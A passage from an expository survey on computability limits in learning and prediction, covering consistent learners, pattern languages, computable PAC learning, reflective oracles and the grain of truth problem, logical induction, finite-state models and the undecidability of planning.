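A learner can be consistent on every computable function if it is given an upper bound s on the index of some correct program. A bound on the program's length would also do, since there are only finitely many programs of each length. The learner starts with all programs up to index s and runs them in parallel on the recorded inputs until each input has received the right value from at least one of them. It drops every program that has returned a wrong value by then, and repeats this with the rest until a round drops none. Its hypothesis is a program that runs the remaining programs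 in parallel and returns the first answer. In the last round, each recorded input gets a right answer before any remaining program returns a wrong one, so the hypothesis is consistent. The set of remaining programs can shrink only finitely often, so the hypothesis converges.

The learner uses the first answer that any surviving program gives, so it never has to decide which of them will give none. This does not contradict Legg's lower bound on the complexity of predictors, which applies to predictors that answer on every sequence. This learner may run forever on data that no program up to s produces. If it also had to be consistent on all such data, the bound s would not let it learn any additional classes.

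### Learning with a delay

Akama and Zeugmann (2008), in *Consistent and Coherent Learning with δ-Delay*, relax the consistency requirement by letting the learner ignore the last δ values. After the learner receives f(0) to f(n), its hypothesis must return f(x) only for x ≤ n − δ. With δ = 0, this is ordinary consistency.

Each increase in δ makes more classes learnable under all three requirements in the table. To separate a delay of 3 from a delay of 2 under T-CONS, Akama and Zeugmann use sequences whose first value is the number of a program for the sequence, and whose value at place x + 3 is at least the number of steps the program needs at place x. A learner with a delay of 3 can therefore use that value to check the program at x, but a learner with a delay of 2 must commit to a hypothesis one value too early.

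No fixed delay δ is enough for every learnable class. A small change to the proof above shows that none is enough for the class U. Program j now adds δ + 1 zeros or δ + 1 ones at a time. The learner must then be right about the first of the new values, so its hypotheses in the two cases differ, and at least one of them differs from its previous hypothesis.

Akama and Zeugmann also study *coherent* learners, which have to be right only about the value at place n − δ. They can learn no more classes than consistent learners can, although their requirement seems much easier to meet. While a coherent learner keeps the same hypothesis, that hypothesis must be right about every place tested since the last change. A consistent learner can copy the hypothesis and store the earlier data in a table.

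### Pattern languages

The class U was built to defeat consistent learners, and theorems of this kind do not show how often such classes arise in practice. Wiehagen and Zeugmann therefore looked for the same effect in a more ordinary problem where consistency is decidable, that of learning *pattern languages*, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1980.

A pattern is a string of letters and variables, such as a x₁ x₂ b. Its language consists of all strings produced by replacing each variable with a non-empty string of letters, using the same string each time a variable appears. The pattern a x₁ x₂ b generates aabbb but not aabba. The learner receives strings, each labeled according to whether the hidden pattern generates it, and has to identify the pattern in the limit.

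Learning by enumeration solves this problem consistently, because an algorithm can test whether a pattern generates a string by trying all replacements that fit. But this test is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, many of which are widely believed to have none. An algorithm is fast here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows at most like a fixed power of the input length.

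Wiehagen and Zeugmann prove that no consistent learner for pattern languages runs in polynomial time unless P = NP. Given labelled strings that some pattern separates, a consistent learner must find a pattern that generates all the positive strings and none of the negative ones. This task is NP-hard, so a consistent learner that ran in polynomial time would give every problem in NP a polynomial-time algorithm.

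A learner that Steffen Lange and Wiehagen published in 1991 runs in polynomial time. It uses only the shortest positive strings it has seen. If the hidden pattern is x₁ b x₁ and the alphabet is a and b, the shortest strings are aba and bbb. The middle letter is always b, while the first and last letters vary together, so these two strings determine the pattern. If the learner has seen only aba and abbab, it guesses the pattern aba, even though that pattern does not generate abbab. It corrects the guess when it receives bbb.

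The time limit applies to each hypothesis, not to the whole learning process. Wiehagen and Zeugmann point out that any slow consistent learner can therefore trivially become a fast inconsistent one by outputting an old hypothesis while it computes the next. This trick saves no work overall, whereas Lange and Wiehagen's method does save work because it never tests whether a pattern generates a string.

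The same method is both fast and consistent if the strings arrive in a fixed order with the shortest first. In domains with a fast membership test, any polynomial-time learner can be made consistent and remain polynomial-time in this sense. The result for patterns thus depends on the hardness of the membership test as well as on P ≠ NP.

### When no algorithm can find the best fit

Statistical learning theory does not require a perfect fit or a final answer. In *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the learner receives labelled examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. With high probability, it must output a hypothesis whose error rate is close to the lowest in a given class. The number of examples it needs may depend on the required accuracy and confidence, but not on the distribution. An agent's history is not a sample of this kind, because the agent's actions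 influence what it observes next.

For labels 0 and 1, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its *VC dimension* is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that members of the class can label in every possible way. When it is finite, a learner can succeed by choosing the member with the fewest errors on the sample, a method called *empirical risk minimisation*. The theorem does not guarantee that an algorithm can find that member.

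Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *On Learnability with Computable Learners*, added the requirement that the learner be an algorithm and its hypotheses computable. They showed that a finite VC dimension then no longer guarantees learnability. In one example, hypothesis hᵢ labels the number 2i with 1. It also labels 2i + 1 with 1 if program i halts when given its own number, and it labels everything else 0. Each hᵢ is computable because it labels at most two inputs 1, and the class has VC dimension 1.

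Suppose a computable learner for this class always outputs a member of the class. If it receives enough copies of the example "2i has label 1", it must output a program for hᵢ, the only member that fits. Running that program on 2i + 1 reveals whether program i halts, so we could use the learner to solve the halting problem.

This difficulty disappears if the learner is *improper*, meaning that it may output hypotheses from outside the class. It can then choose among all functions that label at most two inputs with 1, and an algorithm can easily find the best fit among these. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether every computable class with a finite VC dimension has a computable improper learner. Sterkenburg (2022) proved in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* that one such class has no computable learner, proper or improper.

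*Find a witness or shatter* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) then gave the exact condition for improper learning. For some k, there must be an algorithm that takes any k + 1 inputs and returns a labelling that no member of the class produces. The halting example meets this condition with k = 1. For the pair 2i and 2i + 1, the algorithm returns 0 and 1, and for any other pair it returns 1 and 1. A finite VC dimension guarantees that such labellings exist, but not that an algorithm can find them.

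Sterkenburg showed that if a learner must choose its hypothesis from the class and has a computable bound on the number of examples it needs, it can be used to compute a hypothesis in the class that best fits any given sample. For instance, a sample of 10 examples can be treated as a distribution that draws each example with probability 1/10. Error rates are then multiples of 1/10, so a hypothesis whose error rate is within 1/11 of the lowest in the class must be a best fit. The bound gives the number of draws the learner needs for this accuracy. The procedure runs the learner on every possible series of that many draws and keeps the output with the fewest errors on the sample. At least one series must lead to a best fit, because the learner succeeds with positive probability.

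Without such a bound, a learner may need only an approximate best fit. Delle Rose and colleagues constructed a class that has a computable learner of this kind, although no computable function bounds the number of examples any such learner needs. The learner's excess error on the sample tends to zero as the sample grows, but no algorithm can compute a sample size that is enough for a given accuracy. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) uses the same distinction between exact and approximate best fit, and *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (2025) extends the framework to more than two labels.

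Two recent papers study learners that receive their data one item at a time. *Computable universal online learning* (2025) constructs a class of binary sequences for which a computable learner can make finitely many errors on each sequence, but only if it may run forever without answering on data from outside the class. Every computable learner that always answers makes infinitely many errors on some sequence in the class. Each sequence has a different number of zeros before its first 1, so the successful learner predicts zeros until a 1 appears and then follows the only sequence in the class that fits.

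*The tolerant learning hierarchy for c.e. sets* (2026) relaxes Gold's criterion for learners that receive the members of a semi-decidable set in any order. A final hypothesis counts as correct if it is equivalent to the true one under a chosen relation. For one relation, defined from the halting problem, an unrestricted learner succeeds on every such set, but no computable learner does.

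## Giving probabilities to checks that cannot be finished

The learners in the previous section handled an unfinished check by keeping the hypothesis without running it. An agent can also assign probabilities to the check's possible results. One way uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs are likely to return, including programs that consult the same device. Another uses *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "this program returns this percept", and revises them as more theorems are proved.

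### An oracle that may answer at random

A halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, but not about programs that consult the oracle themselves. An agent with a halting oracle could therefore predict an ordinary environment, but in general not one that contains a second agent with the same oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define a device without this restriction. A question to it consists of a program M, which may toss coins and consult the oracle, and a fraction p. If M always returns 0 or 1, the rules are

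O(M, p) = 1 if M returns 1 with probability greater than p,
O(M, p) = 0 if M returns 1 with probability less than p.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Consider a program L that queries the oracle on whether L itself returns 1 with probability above 0.5, then returns the opposite of the answer. L is similar to the program D that defeats every checker. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability q, so that L returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 0.5, L returns 1 more than half the time, and the rules require q = 1. If q is above 0.5, they require q = 0. The only consistent value is q = 0.5, because L then returns 1 exactly half the time, which is the one case where the oracle may answer at random.

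Fallenstein and colleagues use slightly different rules for programs that may run forever without returning an answer. The oracle must answer 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 if M returns 0 with probability above 1 − p. Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.5, returns 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for every p below 0.5 and 0 for every p above 0.7. For p from 0.5 to 0.7, it may give either answer.

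*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) requires the answers to switch from 1 to 0 at a single point, here somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. The agent treats that point as the probability of a 1. Each question can halve the interval, so the agent can locate the point to within about 0.001 in ten questions, without ever running M. Every model now has probabilities that add up to one, so the agent can compute the likelihood of any history to any accuracy.

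But the agent does not learn which models never return an output. The program Loop, for example, never returns anything, so the oracle's answer is unconstrained for every p strictly between 0 and 1. If the answer switches at p = 1, Loop counts as a model that always predicts a 1, and it fits a history of ones perfectly.

### Why such an oracle exists

A reflective oracle is a pair of infinite lists that are consistent with each other. The first list gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the second gives the probability that each program returns 1. The oracle's answers affect what the programs return, and what the programs return limits the answers that the rules allow. Mathematicians call a consistent pair of this kind a fixed point.

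For L, the second list must contain e = 1 − q, which is a falling straight line on a graph of e against q. The rules require q = 0 when e is below 0.5 and q = 1 when it is above, which forms a step on the same graph. At e = 0.5 they allow any q from 0 to 1, which adds a segment that joins the two halves of the step and crosses the line at q = 0.5. Without this segment, the step and the line would not meet. Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general case with an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which shows that such a crossing exists for all programs at once.

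This proof shows that an oracle exists without giving a way to find one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, supply a search procedure:

1. Number all the questions. At stage k, choose a table of answers to the first k questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k).
2. Run the programs in those questions for k steps, using the table as the oracle, and reject the table if an answer breaks the rules.
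3. If the table passes, extend it to stage k + 1, changing the earlier answers by at most 2^(−k−1). If no extension passes, go back and try another table.

Each check is finite, and the search cannot run out of tables because the rounded answers of a true reflective oracle pass at every stage. Each table has only finitely many extensions, so the search returns to any given stage only finitely often, and the answers converge to a reflective oracle. That oracle is therefore limit computable, but as usual with limit computability, there is no way to tell when an answer is nearly right. The search is also too large to be practical. Stage 10 has 1,025¹⁰ possible tables, or about 10³⁰, which cover only ten questions about programs that run for ten steps.

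Other reflective oracles are not limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an oracle's answers about programs that produce no output are constrained so little that, for any probability measure, some reflective oracle encodes it.

Leike and colleagues also prove that no program can decide halting when given an arbitrary reflective oracle. If one could, it would work with the limit-computable oracle, and deciding halting is enough to calculate a limit to within 1/3. A program could then calculate, without randomness, how the oracle answers a question about that same program, and return the opposite. Because the program uses no randomness, it returns one value for certain, so the oracle must also answer for certain, and the program contradicts it. Since a reflective oracle may answer some questions at random, its answers lack the information needed to decide halting.

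### The grain of truth problem

Reflective oracles are used mainly for agents whose environments contain other agents. Each of AIXI's candidate environments is a program, and no program computes AIXI, so none of them includes a second AIXI. Two agents that try to predict each other by simulation never act, because each has to simulate the other simulating it, without end.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever and update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule. If each player's beliefs give positive probability to what the others really do (a *grain of truth*), play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

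Small examples are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, take all the policies that cooperate until some step t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If a player believes that the opponent uses one of these policies, then one of them is also a best response. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action, the best response can lie outside the class. Adding the missing response changes what the other player should believe, which changes that player's best response, and so on.

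Leike and colleagues solve this by letting every candidate environment be a program that may consult one fixed reflective oracle, with the oracle filling in any missing probability. The Bayesian mixture over these environments is itself such an environment. An optimal policy also needs nothing more than the oracle. To choose between left and right, the agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability

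(V(left) − V(right) + 1) / 2,

where V is the best achievable value after each action, and asks whether this exceeds 0.5. With values of 0.7 and 0.4 the probability is 0.65, so the agent goes left. In a tie it is exactly 0.5 and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are optimal. Ties were one of the obstacles to computing an optimal AIXI in the limit. Here an exactly optimal policy is limit computable, provided that it may randomise.

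An agent of this kind can therefore give positive probability to an environment that contains other agents as powerful as itself.

### Learning to play an unknown game

A grain of truth does not guarantee good play when the agents also have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues use the example of matching pennies, where two players each choose a side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always chooses heads, so player 2 wins only a third of the rounds. Player 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. But neither player will ever experiment if each player's prior gives a high enough probability to worlds where any change of routine leads to zero reward forever.

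Thompson sampling avoids this problem because each agent keeps drawing new models at random and acting on them. If all players do this, the probability that a player's policy is within ε of the best response tends to one in every computable game. The policies are limit computable, so this result doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which is about computable policies.

Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind the 2016 paper, found that the paper had not correctly stated or fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, in which the players know the game and do not explore. They close this gap by constructing a single policy in the class, ζ, that gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other policy in the class gives it. Players who use ζ as their belief about each opponent and respond optimally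 satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. In matching pennies, such players end up choosing each side about half the time if they care almost only about the next round.

Earlier theorems suggested that no such class could exist. John Nachbar's version assumes that for every randomising policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that chooses only actions to which the randomising policy gives more than some fixed probability. The new class lacks this property. One of its policies queries the oracle at step t about what the t-th program is likely to do and then does the opposite, so every deterministic policy in the class eventually reaches a step where it picks an action that this policy would not take. Dean Foster and Peyton Young's version changes the payoffs by small random real numbers, so that exact ties almost never occur and rational players stop randomising. The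 new result covers only countably many games, so it does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs.

The weakest assumption is that all the players consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can differ on ties and on programs that never output anything. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify in the real world, though they speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

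### Keeping silent programs out of the prediction

An oracle that fills in missing probability can also distort the prior. If programs with a fifth of the total weight stop producing output, the oracle may assign that fifth to either outcome, however simple or complex the programs are. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes an oracle that avoids this. It reports only whether a Solomonoff-style mixture of programs gives the next bit a probability above p after a given history. Programs in the mixture may consult the oracle, and those that produce no output add nothing to the probability of either bit. The paper proves that such an oracle exists for every suitable prior, but leaves open whether it is unique.

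The restriction has drawbacks. Before printing each bit, a program must fix a limit on how many questions it will ask. Agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, whereas a reflective oracle allows planning over an infinite future. Each oracle also belongs to one prior, so it does not directly work for agents with different priors.

These agents predict their own actions together with their percepts, so an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can expect the copy to make the same choice, and therefore cooperates.

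### Betting on what a program will return

Reflective oracles are hypothetical devices, and even with the limit-computable ones, an agent cannot know when an answer has become reliable. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use an ordinary algorithm instead in *Logical Induction*. They consider a reasoner that knows a program's text but has not had time to work out its output. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. A shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presents the same method as a partial solution to this problem.

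The method treats probabilities as prices. On day n, the algorithm sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each statement. The share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A separate *deductive process* outputs a growing list of theorems, for example everything Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters. A *trader* is a strategy that buys and sells shares at these prices, in amounts that vary continuously with the prices.

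A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each assignment of true and false to the statements that agrees with the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the market if its losses under all these assignments never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains have no upper limit. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no trader whose strategy takes polynomial time to compute can exploit it.

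For example, let Slow Echo n be a program that counts to 2ⁿ and then returns the latest action. Suppose that on infinitely many days n the price of "Slow Echo n halts" is at most 60 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect the dollar, and then buy the next share priced at 60 cents or less. It would risk at most 60 cents at a time and gain at least 40 cents on each share, so its total profit would grow without limit. Prices that satisfy the criterion must therefore eventually stay above 60 cents, and the same argument works for any price below a dollar.

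### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet the criterion for any deductive process. The first of the construction's three parts finds prices at which a single trader has no reason to trade. The algorithm raises a price if the trader wants to buy and lowers it if the trader wants to sell. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, these adjustments again have a fixed point. Each day involves only finitely many statements, so the algorithm can find suitable prices by searching through fractions.

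The algorithm then goes through a list of all polynomial-time traders, adding more each day, and combines their orders into those of one "supertrader". It limits what each trader can lose, so that a reckless trader cannot cancel out a successful one. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the supertrader could too.

Finally, on day n the algorithm picks prices at which the supertrader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars from that day's orders, whatever turns out to be true. These amounts add up to at most one dollar over all time, so neither the supertrader nor any single trader can exploit the market.

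### What the prices show about halting

Three of the theorems concern sequences of programs q₁, q₂, q₃, … that an algorithm can write down in polynomial time.

- If every program in the sequence halts, the price of "qₙ halts" on day n tends to 1.
- If every program provably never halts, that price tends to 0.
- If no program in the sequence halts, provably or not, the price of "qₙ halts within f(n) steps" on day n tends to 0 for every computable function f.

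The function f may grow far faster than the computing time available. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true, so the program searching for a counterexample runs forever. The price on day n of "this program halts within 2^(2ⁿ) steps" then tends to 0 as n grows. On day 10 the statement concerns about 10³⁰⁸ steps, more than any computer could run. The theorem holds because each of these statements is false and a finite computation would refute it, so a trader could profit by selling shares if the prices stayed high.

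The prices do not settle whether the program will *ever* halt. Peano arithmetic cannot prove of every program that runs forever that it does so, since otherwise a search through all proofs would decide the halting problem. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of a statement tends to 0 only if the theory refutes it, so for the programs without such a proof, the price of "this program halts" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that used the prices as weights would never drop such a model entirely, but would stop expecting an answer from it within any computable time limit.

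The market can also handle a program that consults it about itself. Suppose the n-th program in a sequence calculates the day-n price of "this program returns 1", then returns 1 if the price is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Traders would profit by buying if the price stayed well below 0.5 and by selling if it stayed well above, so the day-n price tends to 0.5. The reflective oracle handles L by answering at random, whereas here the outcome depends on a difference from 0.5 that is too small for traders to use. Once the theorem list includes the n-th program's output, the price of the statement about that program moves to 0 or 1.

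### No computable date for a verdict

The probability assigned to "this model reproduces this history" tends to 1 if the model does reproduce it and to 0 if the model contradicts it, because a finite computation proves either fact. No algorithm can calculate, for every model that answers, how many days an agent must wait before this probability is on the correct side of one half. If one could, reading the probability on the calculated day would give a checker that always stops and is right about every such model, and the program D shows that no such checker exists. This argument is not in the 2016 paper, but it follows directly from the inseparability of the two kinds of model.

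The guarantees about sequences of programs are similarly weak because they hold only in the limit and put no bound on how many early probabilities will be badly wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm uses resources inefficiently and has poor convergence bounds, and call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### From probabilities to a planning agent

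Several planning agents use reflective oracles, but these agents are mathematical definitions, and Leike and colleagues describe their own results as purely theoretical. Wyeth and colleagues also define a version of Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt, Hutter and others proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions instead of searching through future plans, and chooses the next action with the highest value under that prediction. The 2023 proposal assumed that the agent's own policy was among the policies it considered, but did not give a class of policies for which this was true. The policies that can use a reflective oracle form such a class, although the proof that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI still has gaps.

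Logical induction is further from planning. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm makes no decisions, even about which statements to think about next. A planner would need a rule for turning prices into actions. Even then, traders would have little opportunity to correct a wrong price for an action that the agent avoids, because a bet on what happens after the agent presses right pays out only if the agent does so.

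## Restricting the models so that every check ends

If every candidate model always produces an output, the agent has no unfinished checks to assign probabilities to. A designer can guarantee this by forbidding open-ended loops, by giving every model a time limit, or by allowing only tables of states or of recent percepts. Limiting the models' memory also makes every check end. The agent can then always determine whether a model is consistent with the data and, for random models, compute the likelihood. But it may still be unable to find a good model in a reasonable time, or to plan with one it has found.

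### Bounded loops and built-in clocks

In a bounded-loop language, the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts, and no procedure can call itself, so every program stops. Slow Echo is easy to write in such a language, since it counts to a billion and then returns the latest action. It is impossible to write Loop in it, or the Goldbach program, whose search has no limit set in advance.

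The restriction ensures that a check ends, but not that it ends soon. Four nested loops of a billion repetitions each take 10³⁶ steps.

A clock makes every check end, for programs in any language. The designer pairs each program with a computable time limit and a default percept, which the model returns if the program has not answered in time. The default percept is part of the model, so the checker is always right about the clocked model, even when the program inside is D, which otherwise defeats every checker that always stops. But the clocked model may behave differently from the program inside it. With a limit of a million steps and a default of 0, the clocked Slow Echo returns 0, 0, 0. This contradicts the history of three echoes, which Slow Echo itself reproduces.

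### Models with a fixed memory

A deterministic program with a fixed amount of memory can be checked even if it contains open-ended loops, because it must either produce an answer or return to an earlier configuration and so loop forever. With 20 bits of memory, including the record of which instruction comes next, it does one or the other within about a million steps.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, combines a fixed memory with bounded loops. His "finite stochastic loop programs" can use coin tosses but not recursion, and they must declare the size of every array in advance. He argues that physics justifies the memory limit. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2002 that the observable universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information, and Hibbard estimates that a limit of 10¹²⁴ bits will remain valid for a trillion years.

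Hibbard's agent uses the single program q that maximises

P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|),

where P(h | q) is the likelihood of the history h and |q| is the program's length in bits. In one of his examples, the agent takes the actions a, a, b and observes 1, 0, 1. A program that ignores the actions and returns 1 with probability 0.8 has likelihood 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.128. A program with two internal states has likelihood 0.224. That is better by a factor of 1.75, which a single extra bit of length would outweigh, so the agent prefers the two-state program only if it is no longer than the other.

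The search for the best program ends because the agent can always write a program that stores the observations in a table. If this program has n bits, it scores 2^(−n). A longer program scores less even if it predicts every observation with certainty, so the agent only has to examine programs of up to n bits. But storing 100 unpredictable bits takes a program of at least about 100 bits, and there are more than 10³⁰ programs of up to that length. Hibbard concedes that this search takes exponential time and is impractical.

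The winning program may not be the true one. Hibbard shows that, for histories of any fixed length, a program 10 bits longer than the true program scores higher with probability at most 1/1,024. The longer program's likelihoods add up to one over all possible observation sequences, so after the penalty for the 10 extra bits they add up to 1/1,024. The sequences on which it scores higher can therefore have a total true probability of at most 1/1,024. The argument gives no useful bound for programs shorter than the true one. If unlucky early observations mislead the agent about a state that never recurs, the agent may keep a wrong program forever.

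### Hidden states

A finite-state environment model is easy to check because it is a table that lists, for each state and action, the probability of every combination of next state and percept. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the agent receives the percepts but does not see the states, so many different state sequences may have produced the same history.

The agent can avoid listing these sequences by keeping one number per state, the probability that the model produces the percepts so far and ends in that state. In Hibbard's two-state example, these numbers are 0.3 and 0.5 after the first observation. The second observation could only have led to state 0, so the numbers become 0.3 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.56 for state 0 and 0 for state 1. The third leads to state 1 with probability 0.4, so the likelihood is 0.56 · 0.4 = 0.224. With s states, each step takes about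 s² multiplications, however long the history is.

The table can be very large, since a program with n bits of memory can need 2ⁿ states. Rivest and Schapire's *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* (1987) avoids such a large table in some environments by keeping track of tests instead of states. A test is a series of actions followed by an observation, such as "turn left twice and see whether the square ahead is red". Two tests count as one if they give the same result in every state. Suppose a robot can rotate a register of n bits, flip the leftmost bit and read it. This environment has 2ⁿ states but only 2n different tests, one for each bit and one for its opposite. Rivest and Schapire's program learned an environment based on Rubik's Cube, with about 10¹⁹ states, in around two minutes on a 1980s minicomputer, while visiting only about one state in 10¹⁴.

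### What every listable class leaves out

An algorithm can list the bounded-loop programs, the clocked programs with a given limit, or the finite-state tables with rational probabilities. Like any list of total programs, each of these classes therefore omits a computable environment that returns, at each step n, the opposite of the n-th deterministic model's percept.

For bounded-loop programs, the missing environment is an interpreter with one extra instruction. The interpreter needs an open-ended loop, since no bounded-loop program can calculate how long all the others will run. For clocked programs, the missing environment needs somewhat more time than the clock allows. Finite-state models leave out much simpler environments. No finite-state machine can light a lamp only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever, because the gaps eventually exceed its number of states.

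A designer could also admit every program that comes with a proof in Peano arithmetic that it always answers. An algorithm can list these programs by listing the proofs. This class contains nearly every environment anyone would think of writing, but not the environment built against the list, which always answers even though Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it does.

A computable predictor that learns every environment in a class fails in some environment outside the class, because an environment can run the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. Hibbard's appeal to a finite universe does not quite remove this problem. A single computable predictor can learn all environments with at most m bits of memory, but it needs more memory than they do, because otherwise one of them could run it and contradict its predictions. An agent inside an m-bit universe has fewer than m bits, so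 it cannot run this predictor, and Hibbard accepts that it could only approximate his definitions.

### Finding the smallest machine that fits

Checking a deterministic finite-state machine against a history takes one table lookup per step. An agent can easily construct a machine that fits by using a new state for every step, but that machine is useless for predicting the future. An agent that prefers simple explanations needs a small machine, and Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest one that fits is NP-hard.

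Gold's problem concerns *deterministic finite automata* (DFAs), machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. Given a finite set of strings, each labelled "accept" or "reject", the learner must find the smallest automaton that agrees with all the labels. Angluin showed that even deciding whether a two-state automaton fits is NP-hard, though this result holds only if the number of symbols can grow with the data. When the set contains every string up to a given length, a method by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin finds the smallest automaton in polynomial time. Angluin proved that the problem is NP-hard if even a small fraction of those strings is missing.

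*The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth, 1993) shows that even finding an approximately smallest automaton, which would often be good enough, is intractable. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an automaton smaller than the square of the minimum size, or any other fixed power of it. A learner might still predict well with a very large hypothesis, so this result alone does not prove that automata are unlearnable. However, Kearns and Valiant showed that automata cannot in general be learned efficiently from random examples if certain cryptographic problems, such as factoring, are hard.

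An agent's history is a special case, because it is a single unbroken run with a percept after every action. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) proved in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* that the problem is still NP-complete in this case for machines with two possible inputs and two possible outputs.

Their proof adapts a 2020 construction by Zhang that turns graph colouring into a question about machines. Graph colouring is equivalent to scheduling exams in K time slots so that no two exams with a student in common take place at once. The construction uses one input symbol for each exam and one for each clashing pair:

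1. From the start state, the symbol for any exam leads to a state with output −.
2. The symbol for a clashing pair then produces + after one of the two exams and − after the other.
3. One state cannot respond to the same symbol in two ways, so clashing exams must lead to different states. Exams that do not clash may share one.

A machine with K + 1 states can therefore fit the data if and only if K slots are enough. This version restarts the machine before each test. Dumitru and colleagues instead join the tests into one string and put a long run of zeros before each test. The outputs during these zeros force any sufficiently small machine to return to the same state every time, so the problem remains hard even when the agent observes one continuous run. Dumitru and colleagues leave open whether it is also hard to find an approximately smallest machine from a single run of this kind.

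### Learning by asking questions

These hardness results apply to data that the learner cannot choose. In 1987, Angluin showed that a learner can find the smallest automaton in polynomial time if it may ask questions. The Oxford lecture notes *DFA learning* describe two kinds of question. A *membership query* asks whether the automaton accepts a given string. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes an automaton, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a string on which it is wrong.

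Membership queries let the learner compare states. If adding the same ending to two strings gives different results, the strings must lead to different states. The learner records these comparisons in a table and builds an automaton from it. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the learner needs at most n proposals to find an automaton with n states.

An agent can choose its actions, which gives it something like membership queries, but it usually has no teacher and no way to reset the environment. Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, showed how to learn without resets. Their method uses a *homing sequence*, a series of actions whose observed results determine which state the machine has reached. It lets the agent return to a recognisable situation, though not always the same one. The method takes polynomial time and is correct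 with any chosen probability below one, but it still needs counterexamples from a teacher.

Suppose a machine works like a combination lock and does nothing until the agent enters one particular series of 30 left and right presses. It needs only about 31 states, but the agent may have to try about a billion series before it can distinguish the machine from one that never does anything. A teacher could reveal the combination in a single counterexample. Without a teacher, the agent can use its own failed predictions as counterexamples, but these cover only the parts of the machine that it reaches. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* shows that they are enough when a random walk soon visits every state, and gives a polynomial-time method for that case.

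### A known model can still be too hard to plan with

An agent may know a POMDP exactly and still be unable to determine what it can achieve. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, by Madani, Hanks and Condon, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every finite planning problem with probabilistic outcomes, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. The result applies when plans can be any length and the agent has only probabilistic information about the current state.

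The model has finitely many states, but the agent can have infinitely many possible beliefs about them. With two hidden states, its belief is the probability of being in one of them, and this probability can keep taking new values as the agent acts. The undecidability proof uses this to encode the halting problem. In outline, a plan spells out the run of a program one stage at a time, and random transitions in the environment check that each stage follows from the previous one. A plan with a high probability of success exists exactly when the program halts.

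The question is still semi-decidable, because the agent can go through all finite plans and calculate each one's probability of success until it finds a good enough plan.

The result also covers the question of whether some policy can earn more than a given total discounted reward. The agent can at least approximate the best achievable total, because distant rewards hardly matter. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01. An exhaustive search of these 66 steps always ends, although two actions and two percepts already give about 10⁴⁰ histories. The exact comparison remains undecidable, because the best achievable total may equal the given amount, and no finite approximation can then show that it does not exceed it. Without discounting, there is no such cut-off, and even approximating the best probability of success is undecidable.

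### Averaging over context trees

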